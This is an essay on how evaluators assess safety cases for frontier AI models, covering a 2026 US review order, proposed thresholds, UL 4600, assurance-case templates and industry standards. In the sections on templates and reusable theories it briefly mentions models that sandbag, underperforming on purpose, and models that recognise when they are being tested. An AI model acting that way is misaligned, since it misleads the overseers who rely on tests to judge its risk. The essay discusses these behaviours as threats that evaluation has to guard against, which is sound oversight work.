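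Whether (d) follows depends on which decisions the evaluator expects to have to defend. An evaluator without criteria will tend to approve if only refusals need a defence, and to refuse everything if they expect blame for an accident but not for a delay. If they have to explain neither decision, they can do as they like. Nobody seems to have measured how often each of these happens, but the American government's review of new AI models is one example.

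### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a review of AI models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

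The review applies only to models that cross a threshold on a classified benchmark. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed it. Participation is voluntary on paper, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order expressly rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing.

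The agencies assess what a model can do and don't judge safety cases. But the review shows what can happen when developers need a government's agreement and don't know how to get it.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, complained about this in June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the order had created a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The government had already withdrawn public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed. His essay opens with a statement that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views, which suggests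 he has a connection to a company the review affects.

That prediction was too strong. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted nineteen days and OpenAI's restricted rollout lasted two weeks. Both happened in the two months before the government's framework was due, so officials relented without a published standard. This looks more like discretion than blanket refusal. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies fixed something, the officials learned something, or the companies negotiated well.

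### What developers and the public know now

The government finished its framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules by September, while open-source developers were largely left out. Ball's complaint is therefore at least partly out of date for the large companies, but it still applies to their smaller competitors.

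Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sued for the documents on 1 September. Its complaint, set out in Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), is that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. On 30 October, the government replied that it would release nothing. Its index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists 30 withheld records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government's grounds included national security and commercial confidentiality, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on them.

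Seven pages leave little room for detailed criteria, although the classified benchmark may contain some. According to the Associated Press, the federal centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders can't easily work out the criteria from past decisions either.

Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish what it tests for. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The rules state the encryption key length or processor performance at which a company needs permission, while the government's assessment methods stay classified.

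### Proposals for a published threshold

The closest AI equivalent to a cryptographic key length is the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. More efficient training produces the same abilities with less computing, and a little further training can add new ones without exceeding the threshold. De Mooy would use a published threshold only to select models for review, and then test what they can do.

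She also wants every review to end in one of five ways:

- the release proceeds
- the release proceeds with conditions
- the developer deploys the model to a limited group
- the release waits for more evidence, for a limited time
- the government restricts the model under a named legal power

The government would give written reasons for each outcome, and the developer could appeal. An official without criteria would find neither approval nor refusal easy, because both would need reasons.

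Another of her proposals could lead to false acceptance. If the review period ran out, a model would go ahead by default unless the government used a legal power to stop it. This would prevent officials from holding a model indefinitely without a decision, but it would also move the burden of proof to the government and reward a developer for answering slowly. METR needed three to ten weeks for each of its reviews of Anthropic's reports, so a 30-day limit could easily expire with serious questions still open. Pausing the review period whenever the developer owed the reviewers evidence would solve much of this problem.

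The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it. If the threshold is wrong, nobody outside the agency could notice. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to reviewed models. These changes would make errors easier to catch, but a small developer would still not know what the benchmark measured.

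### UL 4600's prompts

Makers of self-driving vehicles also lack a long operating history, but they have had a standard for their safety cases, UL 4600, since 2020. The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published it, and Philip Koopman, the engineer who objects to staged release based only on testing, led the drafting.

UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case and have someone independent assess it. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular sensors or software. Most of the standard consists of prompts, which are topics the case has to address, along with examples and common pitfalls. The prompts cover other road users, maintenance, software updates and much else. Some are mandatory, but the developer can set others aside, in many cases by recording a reason.

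Prompts help most with omissions, which are hard to see in a finished document. For example, the developer of a self-driving car might concentrate on steering and braking and forget that a human driver also notices smoke from the luggage or a passenger who has fallen ill. If a prompt covers the driver's other duties, the developer has to explain who or what will perform them. An evaluator can reject a case that ignores the prompt, even if the evaluator hadn't thought of the smoke either.

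A similar list for the chatbot might include long conversations, users with some training, answers in other languages and tools that the developer adds later. Each item would be there because someone had once overlooked it. The list would be shorter and less reliable than the one for cars, because there are fewer years of known mistakes in frontier AI to draw on. A developer can also respond badly to every item, so the evaluator still has to read the responses.

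### The assurance case guidance

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) applies to any industry, whereas UL 4600 applies to one kind of product. The guidance comes from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. The group included people who write, review and assess assurance cases.

Under the guidance, a case should state and justify the required levels of performance and confidence. It should then compare the system with those levels and list any known deficiencies. Before claiming success, the chatbot's developer would have to state what failure rate it needed and justify the number, not simply report that the model failed 200 tasks.

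The guidance also allows authors to make a claim without evidence if practitioners in the field would consider it self-evident. Mechanical engineers can use this rule safely for many claims about steel. The rule is much riskier in frontier AI, where claims that seem obvious, such as "human oversight would stop this", have turned out to be among the most doubtful, so evaluators there should rarely accept a claim as self-evident.

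Developers may include claims that they don't yet have evidence for, as long as they plan to collect it. The working group warns that these claims can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" if developers later look only for supporting evidence. It wants critical review and a deliberate search for evidence against the claims.

Another rule concerns transfer and requires authors to justify any difference between the conditions in which they collected their evidence and the conditions the claim covers.

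### A template that exposes a missing claim

Suppose the chatbot's developer writes that the model failed every test and therefore cannot materially help a novice make a pathogen. The developer has left out the claim that a model that fails in tests will also fail in use. Someone reading 80 pages of test results could easily assume it without noticing.

Now suppose the developer has to use a template for inability arguments. The template includes a table based on the SCSC's rule, which the developer fills in like this.

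| Condition | In the tests | In use | Why the difference doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | One question | Up to several weeks | |
| Tools | None | Web search | "Search adds little" |
| Skill in writing prompts | Specialists | Novices | Specialists got more out of the model in a trial of 50 tasks |
| Version of the model | Final version | Final version | No difference |

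The empty cell shows that the developer has no argument about long conversations, so the evaluator can refuse the case without proving that such conversations are dangerous. The answer about web search is an assertion, so the evaluator should ask for a test with search switched on. The answer about prompts has evidence behind it, but the evaluator would want to see the trial.

The template helps only with conditions its authors thought of. If it had no row for models that recognise when they are being tested, a developer could complete the table and still have a weak case. A developer could also write "the tests are representative" in every row, and an evaluator could accept this because the form is complete, without checking that the argument is sound.

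### Reusable theories

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 goes further than a template. It uses "theories", which are sub-arguments that experts have examined in advance. Each theory comes with the conditions under which it holds and the defeaters that its users have to rule out. A theory for the chatbot might be that if experts with full access to a model can't get it to complete a task, novices with less access can't either. Its conditions might include that the experts tried for a stated amount of time and that the developer ruled out sandbagging. A developer who used the theory would have to show that these conditions were met, but the evaluator would not need to re-examine the general reasoning.

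Reviewing a shared theory once could save evaluators a lot of work. Suppose an evaluator needs 40 hours to examine the logic of an inability argument from scratch, but only 10 to check whether a case meets a theory's conditions. For 20 cases, the total falls from 800 hours to 200. If specialists first spent another 200 hours examining the theory, the total would still be halved, and the reasoning would get five times as much scrutiny as it would in a single review from scratch.

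But a mistake in the theory would affect all 20 cases, and the evaluators would all have agreed not to look for it. So somebody has to keep a list of the cases that rely on each theory, collect new defeaters, and tell everyone responsible for those cases when a defeater succeeds. For example, the theory about experts and novices might fail if a later model were better at teaching beginners than at answering specialists.

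### Auditors and European standards

A standard is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't understand it. California's AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits. The agency would publish information about the auditors and take reports of misconduct. The bill would also limit auditors' freedom to take jobs with companies they had audited.

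A register would help an evaluator find out whether an auditor had a history of complaints or a conflict of interest. But enrolment would not test an auditor's knowledge, so someone on the register could know nothing about laboratory biology. The register would do more to expose dishonest audits than incompetent ones. It could also make annual audits like those in Illinois more useful by letting outsiders see whether the same few firms approve everybody.

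The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for writing "harmonised" standards under the EU AI Act. A company that follows one of these official standards for a high-risk system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC put the first draft, on quality management, out for public comment in October 2025.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs it has to define criteria for accepting serious risks and report why each model meets them. But the developer chooses the criteria, and it is harder for an evaluator to challenge criteria that are too lenient than to reject a report that fails to meet them.

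### Whether frontier AI has neglected existing practice

Feakins and colleagues think that much of what frontier AI needs already exists in other industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification works only if the researchers adopt those fields' methods as well as the name.

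Safety engineering methods start long before release. A developer identifies hazards, tries to eliminate them, reduces the ones that remain, and records who accepted the leftover risk and why. To address dangerous knowledge of biology, a developer might look first at the training data, then at training the model to refuse, and then at further safeguards. A hazard log would track each problem and the person responsible for it. An evaluator with this log could see that a hazard had disappeared between two versions and ask why, whereas test results from the finished model would not show the change.

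They also object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into "hard standards", because fixed rules would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. Yet they want AI equivalents of ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. The two positions are compatible if the standard specifies what a developer has to show and leaves the argument to the developer, roughly as UL 4600 does.

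There are two good replies to their criticism. First, some established methods don't work on large language models. The critics accept this for formal mathematical proof, and they describe setting safety requirements without industry standards as one of the biggest difficulties. Second, an established method may not be effective. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three critics, had earlier concluded with other colleagues that the evidence for safety cases in general was weak. AI developers who ignore hazard logs are probably making a mistake, but nobody knows how many accidents the logs would prevent.

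Practice has moved towards their position in one respect, since OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies to training runs.

### The case for early, imperfect standards

Other industries took decades to develop their standards, but AI developers release new models every few months. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, therefore argues that companies should adopt rough practices early and revise them often, as they do with their products. He finds waiting for mature methods unattractive because it would mean either halting AI development for a long time or letting it continue without restrictions.

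He also explains why research alone is unlikely to settle the matter in time. To manage the risk of AI-assisted weapons, a company would want to know which steps a model can help with, for which weapons and which people. It may not get firm answers until models that pose the danger exist. Nuclear risk assessment is easier because it concentrates on damage to the reactor core.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, asks critics to focus less on the lack of rigour in early frameworks. He suggests they look instead at how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists the main open questions and eventually answers them.

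This is reasonable advice for judging a framework, but not for judging a safety case. If the chatbot's tests can't support its top claim, the case is still weak, even if the reason is that the field is new. An evaluator can praise the developer for publishing early and still refuse the release.

Frequent revisions also don't necessarily improve a standard. Anthropic's major 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy removed a pledge to pause. An evaluator should therefore record whether each change makes a standard stricter or looser and what evidence prompted it. Judging a case by the standard in force when work on the case began would stop a developer from relaxing the standard to fit a disappointing result.

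Iteration also depends on feedback, which is plentiful for some problems and almost absent for others. A developer will quickly learn that a filter blocks too many biology students, because the students will complain, but it may get no warning that the filter would fail to stop a competent terrorist. Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional similarly argues for learning from public use, and its argument has the same limitation. Early standards are therefore safest where mistakes are frequent, visible and small.

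### Checklists

Some engineers fear that any shared standard will turn into a checklist and encourage the box-ticking that the Nimrod inquiry criticised. General checklists also didn't help reviewers in the software inspection experiments.

A checklist can make a review worse. Suppose a reviewer without one finds half of all serious flaws. With one, the reviewer finds 90% of the serious flaws on the list but only 30% of the others, because the list takes up most of the review time. If the list covers 60% of the serious flaws, the reviewer finds 66% overall. If it covers only 20%, the reviewer finds 42%, fewer than without the list. With these invented rates, a checklist helps only when it covers more than a third of the serious flaws.

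A novel system is more likely to have flaws that nobody has listed, so checklists are least reliable for the systems evaluators most want help with. Evaluators can reduce this problem by first examining the case without the list and writing down every doubt, then using the list to find what they missed. This takes longer, but it keeps the list from narrowing their first reading. They should also add each unlisted flaw they find to the list and count these additions. If most of the serious flaws in recent cases were not on the list when they were found, evaluators should stop relying on it.

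### Standards written by the firms they bind

The companies that signed the White House accord are now writing their own standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they committed to having "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. A company writing its own standard has an obvious reason to choose one it already meets. A group of large companies may instead agree on expensive requirements that keep out smaller rivals.

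Excluding the companies would create other problems. They know the most about their own models, and an official with no stake in a product can still choose a useless test. Ball thought the administration would struggle to write a good standard, partly because nobody he knew there had any experience with frontier AI.

Developers could propose definitions, tests and known defeaters, since outsiders can check these and other developers have some interest in correcting them. A body that gains nothing from a release could set the acceptable level of risk, because that decision concerns the people who might be harmed. It would have to publish its reasons, or developers would again have to guess what the government wanted.

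Evaluators can also test a proposed standard before adopting it by applying it to old cases that careful reviewers have found inadequate. One candidate is Anthropic's argument about automated research, which rested on a survey of 16 employees. If that argument would have met the new standard, the standard is too weak. The drafters shouldn't know which old cases the evaluators will use, because they could then write rules that catch only the faults in those cases.
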